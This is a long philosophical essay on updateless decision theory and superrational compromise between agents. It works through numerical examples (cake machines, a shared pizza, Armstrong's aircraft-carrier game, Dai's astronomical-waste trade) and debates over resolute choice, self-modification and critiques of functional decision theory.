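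The size of the conflict therefore depends on how much the agents' tastes differ. With a taste ratio of 10, the early compromise is worth 11 on average and the late one 6.6. With a ratio of 1.1 and equal weights, even the favoured agent would rather send 1.2 units than keep one. The agents then get 1.2 and 1.32, both more than without a compromise, and neither has a reason to reopen the bargain.

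The outcome would be different if the machine lost some cake in transit, so that each agent could keep 1 unit or deliver only 0.9 to the other. Once the agents knew the flavour, no exchange could benefit them both, because swapping cake would waste some of it. The late compromise would leave them at their original average of 1.5. But under equal weights, the agent who liked the flavour less would still send its cake, because 0.9 units are worth 1.8 to the other agent. The favoured agent would get 1.9 × 2 = 3.8 and the other nothing, an average of 1.9.

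A compromise in this example can therefore produce two gains. The machine adds 20 percent to any cake an agent sends, and the agents can benefit from their difference in taste, but only by sending the cake to whichever of them likes it more. Once they know the flavour, the agent who likes it more can offer only cake of that flavour in return for the other's share, so a new bargain captures only the extra 20 percent.

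Agents who are going to reset their weights therefore get no benefit from learning the flavour. If they had to press their buttons without knowing it, each unit of cake would be worth 1.5 on average to either of them. Each would send 1.2 units and expect 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, the same as under the late compromise. Agents who keep the early weights can use the information to direct the cake, and they expect 2.2. Oesterheld describes information that would shift the weights as potentially harmful, and he wants superrational cooperators to become updateless before they come across it. In this example, though, agents who reset their weights do no worse with the information than without it.

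### One rule, two days

Both compromises can come from the same rule for setting the weights, so neither has to rest on an unfair one. Oesterheld's criterion was that everyone should expect the same gain, and he points out that expected gains depend on what the parties know. Equal weights bring each agent an expected gain of 0.7 on day one, but on day two they bring agent 1 a loss of 1 and agent 2 a gain of 2.4.

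Variance normalization also gives equal weights on day one, because the agents' prospects are symmetric. On day two, agent 2 values every amount of vanilla twice as highly as agent 1 does. This makes its utility vary twice as much across the possible combinations of button presses, so agent 1's utility gets twice the weight. The Nash bargaining solution changes in the same way. If the disagreement point is the outcome without a compromise, the product of the agents' expected gains is highest under the early compromise on day one (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and under the late compromise on day two (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08).

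CLR describes an updateless compromise similarly. The parties still normalize their utilities, but from a hypothetical point at which they could have committed themselves, ignoring what they have since learned about which goals are easy to advance.

Other weights would not have avoided the problem. Suppose the agents plan on day one to use weights of 2 and 1 if the machine makes vanilla, and 1 and 2 if it makes strawberry. Both will gain from the compromise whichever flavour arrives. Each outcome is Pareto optimal once the agents know the flavour, but the plan is not Pareto optimal on day one. Both agents would then prefer a plan in which each gives up the 1.2 it would receive when the flavour is the one it likes less, and in return keeps its own cake, worth 2, when the flavour is its favourite.

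To avoid this waste, the agents have to use the same weights for both flavours. No other plan can then be better for both of them in advance, since the weighted sum is already as large as it can be in each case. But with vanilla, both gain only if agent 1's utility counts between 1⅔ and 2.4 times as much as agent 2's, and with strawberry the roles are swapped. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions, so agents who avoid the waste have to accept that one of them may be harmed. Weights of 2 and 1 for both flavours, for example, give agent 1 an average of 2.8 and agent 2 only 1.2, so agent 2 would do better to stay out.

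Economists studied the general problem long before anyone applied it to superrational agents. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that a rule for choosing how to distribute utility must be utilitarian if it is Pareto optimal and satisfies a linearity condition. A utilitarian rule here maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights in every problem. Linearity can be interpreted as requiring the rule to give the same result whether the parties apply it before or after they learn the facts. The Nash solution adjusts its weights to each problem, so its result can depend on when the parties apply it.

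### Two ways to be worse off

The early compromise leaves agent 1 with 1 unit less utility than it would have with no compromise, and 1.2 units less than it would have under a new compromise the agents might negotiate on day two.

Agent 1 can recover the first loss without any help. Under the early compromise, agent 2 is keeping its own cake anyway, so agent 1 gets 1 instead of 0 simply by pressing the other button. To recover the second loss, it needs agent 2 to switch buttons instead. If agent 1 went on sending its cake and agent 2 began to send too, agent 1 would get 1.2, but agent 2's utility would fall from 4.4 to 2.4. (If the two agents' choices are correlated, agent 1 may not be able to change its own choice while agent 2's stays the same, a complication that matters for whether it should keep the bargain.)

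The two standards also support different complaints. If a party is worse off than it would have been without any compromise, it can reasonably wish that nobody had thought of the idea. If it is worse off only compared with a new bargain, it still gains from cooperation, but less than it could now demand. In the cake machine, the unlucky agent has both complaints whenever the early and late compromises differ, but in other examples a party has only one of them.

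### A pizza and an aircraft carrier

CLR imagines two brothers dividing a pizza, one of whom likes pizza much more and is much hungrier. Ordinarily, the fair division would be half each. But their appetites depend partly on luck, such as the genes they were born with or the experiences that shaped their tastes. If they had agreed on a method before knowing who would be hungrier, it would have been rational for both to let the hungrier one have more.

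CLR gives no figures, but suppose the pizza has ten slices. Suppose also that the less hungry brother's utility is the square root of the number of slices he eats, and that the hungrier brother gets twice as much utility from the same number.

| Division | Less hungry brother | Hungrier brother | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five slices each | 2.24 | 4.47 | 3.35 |
| Two for the less hungry, eight for the hungrier | 1.41 | 5.66 | 3.54 |

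A brother who thought he was equally likely to be either one would choose the second division. But if the brothers bargained after finding out who was hungrier, and neither could eat without an agreement, the Nash solution would give them five slices each. Doubling the hungrier brother's utility function doesn't change the Nash solution.

Whether the less hungry brother has lost anything depends on what would have happened without an agreement. If neither brother would have eaten, his two slices are a gain, though a smaller one than he could now bargain for. If each had already paid for half the pizza, he is giving up three of his own slices, and he ends up with less than he would have had without an agreement and less than he could now bargain for.

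The two agents in the cake example knew about the machine before they knew the flavour, and could have settled their weights then. The brothers in the pizza example may never have had such a moment. CLR appeals instead to points in the past when they could have made an agreement, and arguably should have. It also mentions a stronger and more contested form of updatelessness that does not depend on earlier commitments at all. The further the example moves from a real occasion for agreement, the less obvious it is that the hungrier brother is owed anything. CLR also doubts whether people can stick to an updateless compromise once they discover that they are on the losing side, a worry that does not arise for the idealized agents with the buttons.

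Oesterheld credits Stuart Armstrong with a 2010 game that illustrates a somewhat similar point. Two players bargain over a few euros, and neither gets anything unless they agree. They can take €2 each, or one can have €3 and the other €1. The only other option gives the first player an aircraft carrier and the second player nothing.

If the players already know which of them has been offered the aircraft carrier, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that player roughly an even chance of getting it and the other roughly an even chance of getting €3. Now suppose they have to choose a rule before they know who will have the offer. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each player has about a one in four chance of getting the ship. If they agree that whoever has the offer takes the ship, each has a one in two chance. A player who values the ship at more than a few euros will prefer the second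 rule.

The player who misses out gets nothing under this rule, but would also have got nothing without an agreement. That player loses only relative to a new bargain, and the loss is small, about €1.50 in expectation, while the other player gains an extra 50% chance of a ship. For the cake agents, the loss and the gain are much closer in size, since one agent loses 1.2 units of utility and the other gains 2. Someone might think that agent 1 may go back on the early compromise but that the unlucky player in Armstrong's game should let the ship go. The reason might be either the size of the stakes or the fact that only agent 1 ends up with less than it could have had alone.

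Armstrong's game also shows how general the argument for fixed weights is. The outcomes need not be mirror images, and the players need not face the same kind of choice each time. If they are uncertain which game they will play, they can avoid waste by fixing a rate of exchange between their utilities and maximizing the resulting sum in whichever game they get. But they still have to agree on the rate, and each will want one that favours its own utility. In the cake example, the symmetry of day one suggested a rate. Players with different prospects would have to bargain over it, and any bargaining method would again raise the questions about scales and disagreement points.

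The loss in Armstrong's game would be easy to repair if the players could pay each other. The new owner of an aircraft carrier could hand over €5 at little loss, and both players would do better than under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. But the rules do not allow payments, and agent 2 has no button that would repay agent 1 without giving up part of what made the early compromise worthwhile.

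## Losses repaid elsewhere and losses never repaid

Agent 2 cannot repay agent 1, but agents at other machines might. Suppose the world contains many cake machines, each shared by a strawberry lover and a vanilla lover. Half the machines make strawberry, half make vanilla, and all the agents reason alike. Under the early compromise, a strawberry lover at a vanilla machine sends its cake to the vanilla lover and gets nothing. But vanilla lovers at the strawberry machines also send their cake away, so the strawberry lovers there get all of it. Whether this makes up for the first strawberry lover's loss depends on what that agent cares about.

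### A world full of cake machines

Oesterheld's example has only one machine, and the figures below extend it to many. Suppose a strawberry lover wants everyone with its tastes to enjoy cake, wherever they are. Finding that its own machine makes vanilla tells it nothing about the overall mix, because it already knew that half the machines do. Strawberry lovers still average 2.2 per machine under the early compromise, against 1.8 under the late one and 1.5 without any. These averages are now over machines that all exist, whereas with a single machine they were over two possibilities, only one of which came about.

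An updateful agent can therefore accept the local loss, provided it reasons evidentially. Sending its cake is evidence that other agents in the same position send theirs, including the vanilla lovers at strawberry machines. If they all decide alike, sending costs strawberry lovers 1 unit of utility at each vanilla machine and brings them 2.4 at each strawberry machine. The agent can work this out from what it knows now, without going back to the probabilities it held before it saw the flavour. (A causal reasoner would keep its cake, because its button has no effect on other machines.)

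An agent that cares only about the cake it eats gets 0 from the early compromise, and the 4.4 at a strawberry machine goes to someone else. Before it knew which machine it would share, it too expected 2.2 from the compromise, but it has to be updateless to act on that expectation now.

Caring about more machines doesn't help either if a single coin toss decided the flavour of every machine. If the toss came up vanilla, no machine makes strawberry, and the early compromise leaves all strawberry lovers with nothing. The table shows the average utility per machine that the agent cares about, once it knows that its own machine makes vanilla.

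| Whose cake the agent cares about | No compromise | Early compromise | Late compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with its tastes, if half the machines make strawberry | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Everyone with its tastes, if every machine makes vanilla | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Only its own, in either world | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

Nesov assumed that the coin did not split the many-worlds branches evenly, which ruled out repayment in other branches. If it had split them evenly, an agent who cared about its counterparts could have paid the $100 knowing that others like it were collecting $10,000.

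So an agent needs to be updateless only when nothing in the actual world makes up for its loss, or when it cares only about itself and other agents' gains don't count. Otherwise, evidential reasoning is enough.

Many agents presumably fall between the extremes. Suppose an agent gives its own machine an importance of 1 and all the other machines together an importance of $W$. Under the early compromise, the agent loses 1 at home compared with no compromise, and strawberry lovers gain an average of 0.7 elsewhere, so the agent gains overall if $W$ is above about 1.43. For the agent to prefer the early compromise to the late one, $W$ has to be above 3, because the agent gives up 1.2 at home for an average gain of 0.4 elsewhere.

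### Cooperation with distant civilizations

The main application of this reasoning is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld first called multiverse-wide superrationality. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* page lists writing on ECL and says it is not one of the center's current research priorities.

ECL assumes a world large enough to contain many agents who think about such problems. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical theory with this consequence, including one with a single universe that goes on forever. In such a world, even weak correlations can matter. Suppose only 0.01 percent of agents correlate with us, but they number a billion. If our cooperation makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect 10 million more cooperators.

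He distinguishes this from a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. If a box holds a million balls and each has an independent one in a thousand chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. Similarly, if the decisions of those billion agents are mostly independent of one another, some of the agents will very probably cooperate because of the correlation.

Large numbers don't guarantee that cooperation is worthwhile, though. In the world of cake machines, a strawberry lover who sends its cake raises by $c$ the probability that vanilla lovers at strawberry machines send theirs, but it also raises by $c'$ the probability that other strawberry lovers at vanilla machines give theirs up. With so many agents, its own unit of cake hardly matters, so sending is worthwhile roughly when $2.4c > c'$. That means its correlation with agents who have the opposite taste must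 be at least 42 percent as strong as its correlation with those who share its taste. Adding more machines increases the gains and the losses in the same proportion.

The condition fails completely if we correlate only with near-copies of ourselves, who would mostly share our goals. Oesterheld is sceptical of this objection, since two agents can use the same decision theory and want very different things. This suggests that $c$ is above zero, but doesn't establish how it compares with $c'$. Someone who cooperates on superrational grounds learns nothing about people who find superrationality ridiculous, since they don't share her reasons.

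The parties must also care about what happens far away. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, a civilization in an inaccessible part of the multiverse whose members think about decisions much as we do but care only about their own species. Our universe can't support Namuhs, so we could do nothing for them. As for humans, he notes that most people in rich countries would save a child from drowning in a nearby pond, but they give fairly little to charity and prefer local causes. He infers that most people are altruistic to some extent but care more about events nearby. In the notation above, their $W$ is positive, but the evidence from charity doesn't show whether it is above 3.

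According to Oesterheld, it makes sense to help a civilization that can't help us, because this makes it more likely that we receive help from others whom we can't help. The cake machines work the same way: the vanilla lover who receives the agent's cake sends nothing back, and the repayment comes from vanilla lovers at machines the agent will never see.

### How much news should shift the weights

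Oesterheld doubts that the weights in such a compromise would shift much once the parties have considered a few basic factors. To revise its expected gains substantially, a party would need broad and reliable knowledge of the decisions its collaborators face across the multiverse and how those decisions affect different values. Even if a party learns that the weights put it at a disadvantage in its own universe, they may not do so in others.

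This is convincing for local news. A strawberry lover with wide concerns has no reason to reopen the bargain just because its own machine makes vanilla, provided it knows the overall mix. If a share $q$ of all machines make strawberry, strawberry lovers average $4.4q$ under the early compromise, $1.2(1+q)$ under the late one and $1+q$ without any. They do best under the early compromise when $q$ is above 37.5 percent. Below about 29 percent, the early compromise is worse for them than no compromise.

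But Oesterheld argues from ignorance, and ignorance about the overall mix can make the weights less stable. Suppose an agent at first considers every value of $q$ equally likely and treats its own machine as a random sample. After seeing vanilla, it expects only a third of machines to make strawberry. The early compromise is now worth 1.47 to it and the late one 1.6, so a single observation has changed its preference. If it had already inspected a hundred machines and found fifty of each flavour, it would still clearly prefer the early compromise after the same observation, at 2.18 to 1.79. Ignorance about the multiverse is therefore not enough to support the claim that weights should shift little, which requires some positive reason to think that different values do about equally well across it.

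Some discoveries are also about the whole world at once. Dai described one in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (2014). Astronomical waste is the value lost while the resources of space go unused. LessWrong's entry *astronomical waste* discusses this loss as a reason for colonizing space. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation. By the time Dai wrote, the best guess was that it could support only about $10^{120}$ operations before life and deliberate computation became impossible.

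Dai imagines two people back when the question was open. Tom is a total utilitarian, who wants as much welfare as possible over the whole future, and Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near term. Each gives a probability of one half to the limit of $10^{120}$ operations and one half to a vastly larger number, 3^^^3, which is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. They could have agreed that Tom would give Eve everything he owned, $1 million, if the universe turned out to be small, and that Eve would give Tom $100,000 if it turned out to be large.

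Eve's expected gain is $450,000. Tom's expected loss in dollars is the same, but he still gains by his own standards if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe. With Dai's numbers, the ratio is far greater than that. This resembles the early compromise with a very high taste ratio, since each party gives up resources in the case where the other values them more.

Tom cares about everyone who will ever live, but once the universe turns out to be small, nothing compensates him, because there is no large universe in which Eve's money goes to what he values. His case is in the second row of the table, so he would have to be updateless to honour a deal he never made. If universes of both sizes existed, and people like Eve in the large ones were paying people like Tom, evidential reasoning might be enough.

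Dai then considered a similar trade between the moral theories that one person finds plausible. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is true should imagine a parliament where each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates who cared a lot about astronomical waste would have traded away their votes in a small universe for more votes in a large one. Since the universe now looks small, delegates who care little about astronomical waste would control the parliament. Dai still cared about it, and asked whether he should act as if his delegates had made the trade.

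He did not answer the question. In the discussion below the post, he said that the result had made him more sceptical of the parliament. But he also saw a drawback to forbidding trades, because a person might then choose an option even though every theory she takes seriously rates some alternative at least as highly. He restated the argument in a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, and conceded there that a total utilitarian may not accept it "for various reasons".

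One commenter objected that updatelessness was unnecessary here. A philanthropist who divides her money between short-term and long-term causes will spend more on the short-term ones if she learns that the universe is small, because her money now does less good in the long term. This is true if she maximizes a sum with fixed weights, but keeping the weights fixed has the same effect as honouring the trade. A parliament that bargained again after the discovery might give the long-term delegates a larger share, and those delegates would need some reason not to ask for it.

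Dai's example makes Oesterheld's claim about stable weights harder to accept. A single finding in cosmology can change the stakes for a whole family of values, even if we learn no details about distant civilizations. Oesterheld might count the size of the universe among the basic factors the parties should consider first. But he also cites unresolved issues in physics as examples of how little we know, and resolving any of them could lead to another such discovery.

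### When it is better not to know yet

Oesterheld wants cooperators to become updateless before they encounter harmful information. His clearest example of such information comes from a different game, in which twenty similar reasoners each choose whether to add $2 to everyone else's payoff or $5 to their own. If they all choose to help the others, each gets $38. But on the way to post her answer, each player meets a postal worker who can predict the others' answers almost perfectly and tells her what they will be. Her own choice no longer gives her useful evidence about theirs, so she takes the $5. Everyone else does the same, and each gets only $5.

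A prediction that everyone else would help would have done the same damage. Oesterheld concludes that the players should commit to helping before they meet the postal worker. None of them needed the prediction to play well, so in this game it only harms them.

The flavour of the cake is different because the agents need it to decide where to send the cake. But suppose they could leave instructions for the machine on day one, such as "send if it is vanilla, keep if it is strawberry". With equal weights, each would expect 2.2. If they heard the flavour before writing the instructions and reset their weights, each would expect only 1.8, which is 0.4 less. The instructions are a precommitment, and an updateless agent would get the same 2.2 without them. In this example, the news is harmful only if it arrives while the agents can still change their weights and before they need it to act.

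Tom and Eve would also lose if they learned the size of the universe before thinking of the deal, because one of them would then have no reason to agree to it.

Cooperators need not avoid information in general. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* considers an agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) that rewrites its own decision rule. On this account, the new agent keeps trying to benefit those whose decisions correlated with its predecessor's at the time of the change. It still looks for evidence about who they were, and it changes whom it helps as it learns more. When the agents involved can gather evidence that brings their estimates of the correlations closer together, they may even give up something to get it.

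Finnveden also argues that the new agent does not cooperate in the same way based on correlations that arise after the change. This complicates the advice to become updateless early, because an agent that rewrites itself too soon may miss partners with whom it would later have correlated. If it waits, though, it may learn something that makes it abandon a good bargain.

In Oesterheld's claim, "harmful" also means harmful as judged before the news arrives. An unlucky agent that learns the flavour before it has ever thought about compromise has no reason to regret learning it, because it does better under the late compromise than it would have under the early one.

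## The argument for keeping the bargain, premise by premise

Suppose agent 1 thought about compromise in good time. On day one it settled on equal weights, and on day two it finds out that the machine makes vanilla. Nothing forces it to press the button that sends its cake away, and if the world holds only one machine, no gains elsewhere make up for the loss. The argument that it should send the cake anyway has four premises:

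1. Before it knew the flavour, the agent rationally preferred the policy of keeping the early compromise.
2. It would have bound itself to that policy if it could.
3. If it would have been rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform the act without having bound oneself.
4. Learning that one has lost does not change this.

### Preferring the policy in advance

On day one, the agent prefers the early compromise because it has the highest average, at 2.2 compared with 1.8 for the late compromise and 1.5 for none. These figures assume that agent 2 would have sent its own cake if the machine had made strawberry. Even an agent that was sure of this might dislike the risk, since the early compromise brings it either 4.4 or nothing, while the late one guarantees at least 1.2.

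The standard reply is that an agent's utilities already reflect its dislike of risk. Some philosophers, notably Lara Buchak, think that a rational agent may be more cautious than this and give a gamble's worst outcome more weight than its probability. On this view, a gamble with two equally likely outcomes is worth the worse one plus $r$ times the difference between them. An agent that maximizes expected utility has an $r$ of 0.5, and a cautious agent has a lower one.

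| | Value if $r = 0.5$ | Value if $r = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Early compromise | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Late compromise | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The more cautious agent prefers no compromise to the early compromise. The early compromise is best only if $r$ is above 0.375.

This limits the premise but only slightly weakens the argument. The updateless rule maximizes expected utility, so an agent that follows it has an $r$ of 0.5. Two very cautious agents would choose the late compromise on day one, so they would never have to decide whether to keep a losing bargain.

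### Would the agent have bound itself?

Agent 1 might not bind itself to a policy it prefers, because it can bind only itself and most of what it hopes to gain depends on agent 2. If it promises to send vanilla, it loses 1 unit half the time, or 0.5 on average. In return, it hopes that agent 2 will send strawberry, which would gain it 2.4 units half the time, or 1.2 on average.

A causal reasoner would therefore not bind itself. Agent 2 can't see what agent 1 does on day one, so agent 1's promise has no effect on agent 2. (The counterfactual mugging is different, because Omega's prediction would take account of any promise the agent had made before the toss.)

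An evidential reasoner would bind itself only if doing so was good evidence that agent 2 was doing the same. Finnveden describes a case in which this evidence is missing. Alice and Bob each choose a successor to play a prisoner's dilemma in which a player can pay $1 to send the other $10. The successor can be either a program that always defects or an updateless evidential agent. Two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike. But Alice thinks her choice is no evidence about which successor Bob will choose or what that successor will do. She thinks there is a 50% chance that he will choose the updateless agent.

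An updateless successor would pay, because under Alice's prior paying is worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and refusing about nothing. But Alice thinks that Bob's successor has the same chance of paying whichever successor she chooses. If that chance is one half, she expects $5 from choosing the defector and $4 from choosing the updateless agent, so she chooses the defector. Finnveden suspects that evidential agents in general would not choose a fully updateless successor, because an evidential agent has no reason to want favours for agents that will correlate with the successor but not with itself. The argument assumes that nobody can predict or observe anyone else. If the successors could inspect each other, the updateless agent would be a much better choice.

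In the cake example, suppose that agent 1 binding itself raises the probability of agent 2 doing so by $c$. Binding is then better than having no compromise if $1.2c > 0.5$, so $c$ must be above about 42 percent. Oesterheld's two agents reason about compromises in exactly the same way on day one, so $c$ is close to 1 and both would bind themselves, though only to this bargain and not to the updateless rule in general. If they had not begun to reason alike until day two, neither would have had a reason to bind itself on day one.

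Finnveden's work also suggests what an agent would include in such a commitment. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. If Alice makes a choice, Bob becomes 50 percentage points more likely to make the corresponding one, but her choice tells her nothing about Carol's. Bob's choice is evidence about Carol's in the same way, and Carol's about Alice's. Alice gains nothing if Bob sends money to Carol. But if Alice sends money to Carol, whose choice is evidence about her own, the corresponding choice for Bob is to send money to Alice. She therefore expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

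Suppose the 50 points are an average of two equally likely cases, one with complete influence and one with none. Each player can pay 10 cents to find out which case holds for a given pair. If Alice pays Carol only after finding that she can influence Bob, Bob will be selective in the same way, and her expected gain falls to $0.25 even before she pays for the information. If she pays Carol only after finding that Carol can influence her, she expects to receive $1.50 and spend $0.60, a gain of $0.90.

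So an agent that binds itself has reason to include an escape clause, in case it learns that the other party's choices never correlated with its own. The flavour of the cake wouldn't trigger the clause, because it is no evidence of how the two agents reasoned on day one. Agent 1 could therefore include the clause and still have to send its vanilla.

A separate question is whether an agent that is already updateless would want to stay that way. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which an agent has no wish to change how it decides. They say that a property "tiles" if it persists in this way. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For every policy that includes self-modification,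 another policy produces the same behaviour without it. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation decides everything and the agent never has to trust a later self, so they turn to Dai's first version of the rule, which picks one action at a time. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself, as Dai's two copies did, and it may settle for a poor choice simply because it expects its other self to make the same one.

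In their second theorem, they assume there are no such traps and conclude that the agent has no wish to modify itself. They concede that the agent's trust in itself then comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". In their third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure without knowing which actions it will choose. But each modification can change only one entry in the policy, and the agent has to know how good its best choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches.

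The third theorem also has a fairness assumption, which is that modifying oneself now to do something later is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way now and then doing the later thing unmodified. Finnveden's case conflicts with this assumption. For Alice, the two options differ because her successor's payment would be evidence about Bob's successor, but her choice of her own successor is not. The two decisions could differ widely if the later self were much more capable than the earlier one or reasoned very differently. Agent 1 has only a day between its decisions, and by assumption it reasons like agent 2 throughout, so the premise that it would have bound itself holds in the cake example, even though it fails as a general claim.

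### Acting as if bound

Agent 1 has not bound itself, and philosophers disagree about what follows from that. An agent that practises sophisticated choice predicts what it will want to do later and plans around it. On day one, it foresees that it would refuse to send its vanilla, so it does not count the early compromise among its options. It either settles for the late compromise or gives up some value for a device that will bind it. The device is worth up to 0.4 to it, because the early compromise is worth 2.2 in advance and the late one 1.8.

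The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier defended resolute choice, which does not need the device. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best and carries it out, even if it would choose differently starting afresh. Derek Parfit took a third position, that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. He could agree that agent 1 should bind itself on day one, but would not conclude that sending the cake is rational on day two.

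| | If a binding device is available on day one | If no device is available | Is it rational to send the vanilla unbound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated choice | Buys it for up to 0.4 | Expects 1.8 from the late compromise | No |
| Resolute choice | Has no need of it | Expects 2.2 from the early compromise | Yes |
| Parfit's view | May rationally use it | Has no reason to send the cake when the time comes | No |

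The positions in the first and third rows are compatible, because sophisticated choice is a way of planning and Parfit's view is about how to judge the planned act.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates the appeal of Parfit's view with an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*, his critique of a theory closely related to the updateless rule. Stormy is considering blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion. If he refused and exposed her, his secret would come out too and both would suffer, so he does better to pay. Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. If Donald were irrational enough to expose her anyway, and she knew it, she would leave him alone. He therefore has a good reason to become that sort of person. But if she does blackmail him, exposing her will still hurt him more than paying.

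Schwarz also suggests a way to get the benefits without calling the later act irrational. If Donald were proud enough to prefer taking Stormy down with him, exposing her would be rational even for a causal reasoner. A similar change in preferences works for the cake. If agent 1 counts agent 2's utility at least 0.42 times as much as its own, it will send its vanilla, since 2.4 × 0.42 is slightly more than 1. If it counts agent 2's utility less than 1.67 times as much as its own, it will still keep its strawberry. Any weight between these two figures therefore produces the behaviour that the early compromise requires.

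An agent that adopted the compromise utility function as its own goal on day one would have done this, and on day two it would see no loss. But changing one's goals is a way of binding oneself. An agent that still cares only about its own cake hasn't made that change, so it can't appeal to it.

Defenders of resolute choice need a reason that applies to this agent too, and consistency over time is an obvious candidate. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz states the principle that a plan is rational to choose if and only if it is rational to carry out. One might expect this to hold for agents whose basic desires are stable, who update in the standard way, and who know that they will choose rationally. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, he examines how some forms of causal decision theory violate it. But the principle doesn't favour either side here, because a resolute agent satisfies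 it by treating the plan to send vanilla as rational to carry out, and a sophisticated agent does so by saying that the plan was never rational to choose.

Kollin made a similar point in an online discussion with Dai. A sophisticated agent refuses to pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, but it isn't dynamically inconsistent, because it never adopts a plan that it will later abandon. Dai proposed a different test, which he called self-endorsement. An agent passes if it would keep its decision theory even when it could adopt any other. A sophisticated agent that had not yet heard how Omega's coin fell would fail, because it would switch to a theory under which it would pay.

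Kollin linked this to earlier philosophical work on "self-recommending" theories. Such a theory permits its own use when an agent applies it to the choice between theories. He thought it wasn't immediately clear whether sophisticated or resolute choice passes this test, but he agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself. He also pointed out that philosophers sometimes use "resolute" to mean able to make an internal commitment, and sometimes to mean sensitive in a particular way to the earlier stages of a decision. The difference matters for agent 1 because, if resoluteness is an internal commitment, a resolute agent has bound itself after all, and we can't infer anything from its success about agents that haven't.

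Self-endorsement is the best support for this premise, but it doesn't establish it. Adopting a decision theory has consequences, and the theory with the best consequences may not be the one that gives the right answers. In the same way, an accurate theory of medicine might imply that a patient should believe in a placebo. The updateless rule can also fail to endorse itself. If an updateless agent's early choices correlate with different agents than its later choices do, it may want a successor that doesn't follow the rule.

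DiGiovanni rejects the demand for consistency altogether, drawing on the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On this view, a person at different times is no more a single decision-maker than two different people are. Earlier and later selves mostly share their values but have different evidence, and no one point of view is privileged over the others. Agent 1 on day two would then have no special duty to carry out what agent 1 on day one preferred. Someone who accepts this view can still recommend becoming resolute on day one, because the resolute agent gets, without giving anything up, what a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.4 to get. But on day two, that advantage is no longer a reason for an agent that did not become resolute to keep the bargain.

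### When the loss is certain

If the best plan gives agent 1 a reason to send its cake, the news about vanilla doesn't seem to change that reason, because the plan already specified what to do in that case. So a critic who finds it absurd to follow the plan after the news also has a reason to doubt the premise about acting as if bound. Critics have looked for cases in which the absurdity is hard to deny.

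Their main target is functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. An FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT recommended each act available to it. In the cases below, it does what an updateless agent would do and gives up something in its actual situation, because agents who do so fare better overall.

MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, argues that any plausible theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, decision-makers who know what state the world is in and what each act will bring them should choose the act with the highest utility, and they don't need expected utility theory to work this out.

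His example, Bomb, involves two open boxes, of which a person must take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes that box will slowly burn to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the person to find out which box she would take. The predictor put the bomb in the left box if the prediction was "right", and otherwise put nothing in it. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was "right" and that the bomb is therefore in the left box. The person is the last one in the universe, has a happy life, and will never again meet another agent or face a choice that anyone has predicted.

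According to MacAskill, FDT recommends the left box even though the person in the example can see the bomb in it, while causal and evidential decision theory both recommend the right one. FDT's answer follows from comparing policies in advance. A policy of taking the left box even if one sees a bomb there carries a one in $10^{24}$ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right box will almost certainly lose $100. The first policy is better unless burning to death is at least $10^{24}$ times as bad as losing $100.

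In one of Schwarz's own cases, a version of the blackmail story, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting how people respond, though not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face a similar situation again. FDT recommends refusing, since people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He calls the recommendation insane, but admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

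In Schwarz's version of the problem with transparent boxes, a demon puts the million in the right box only if it predicts that the participant will leave the left box alone. FDT recommends taking only the right box, whatever it contains. A participant who follows FDT and sees that the right box is empty therefore gets nothing, although she could have had the $1,000 in the left one. Schwarz also describes a prisoner, Twinky, who plays the prisoner's dilemma against her clone. FDT recommends silence, which gets them one year each instead of five, but Schwarz thinks that Twinky should confess.

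Defenders reply that one should judge policies rather than individual acts, and that Guaranteed Payoffs would rule out too much. Suppose a reliable predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, to win $2 or lose $1. Nobody enforces the bet, but the predictor pays only agents it expects would pay if they lost. An agent that always takes the highest certain payoff keeps its dollar when it loses, so it never collects when it wins. An agent that pays its losses expects to gain 50 cents per bet.

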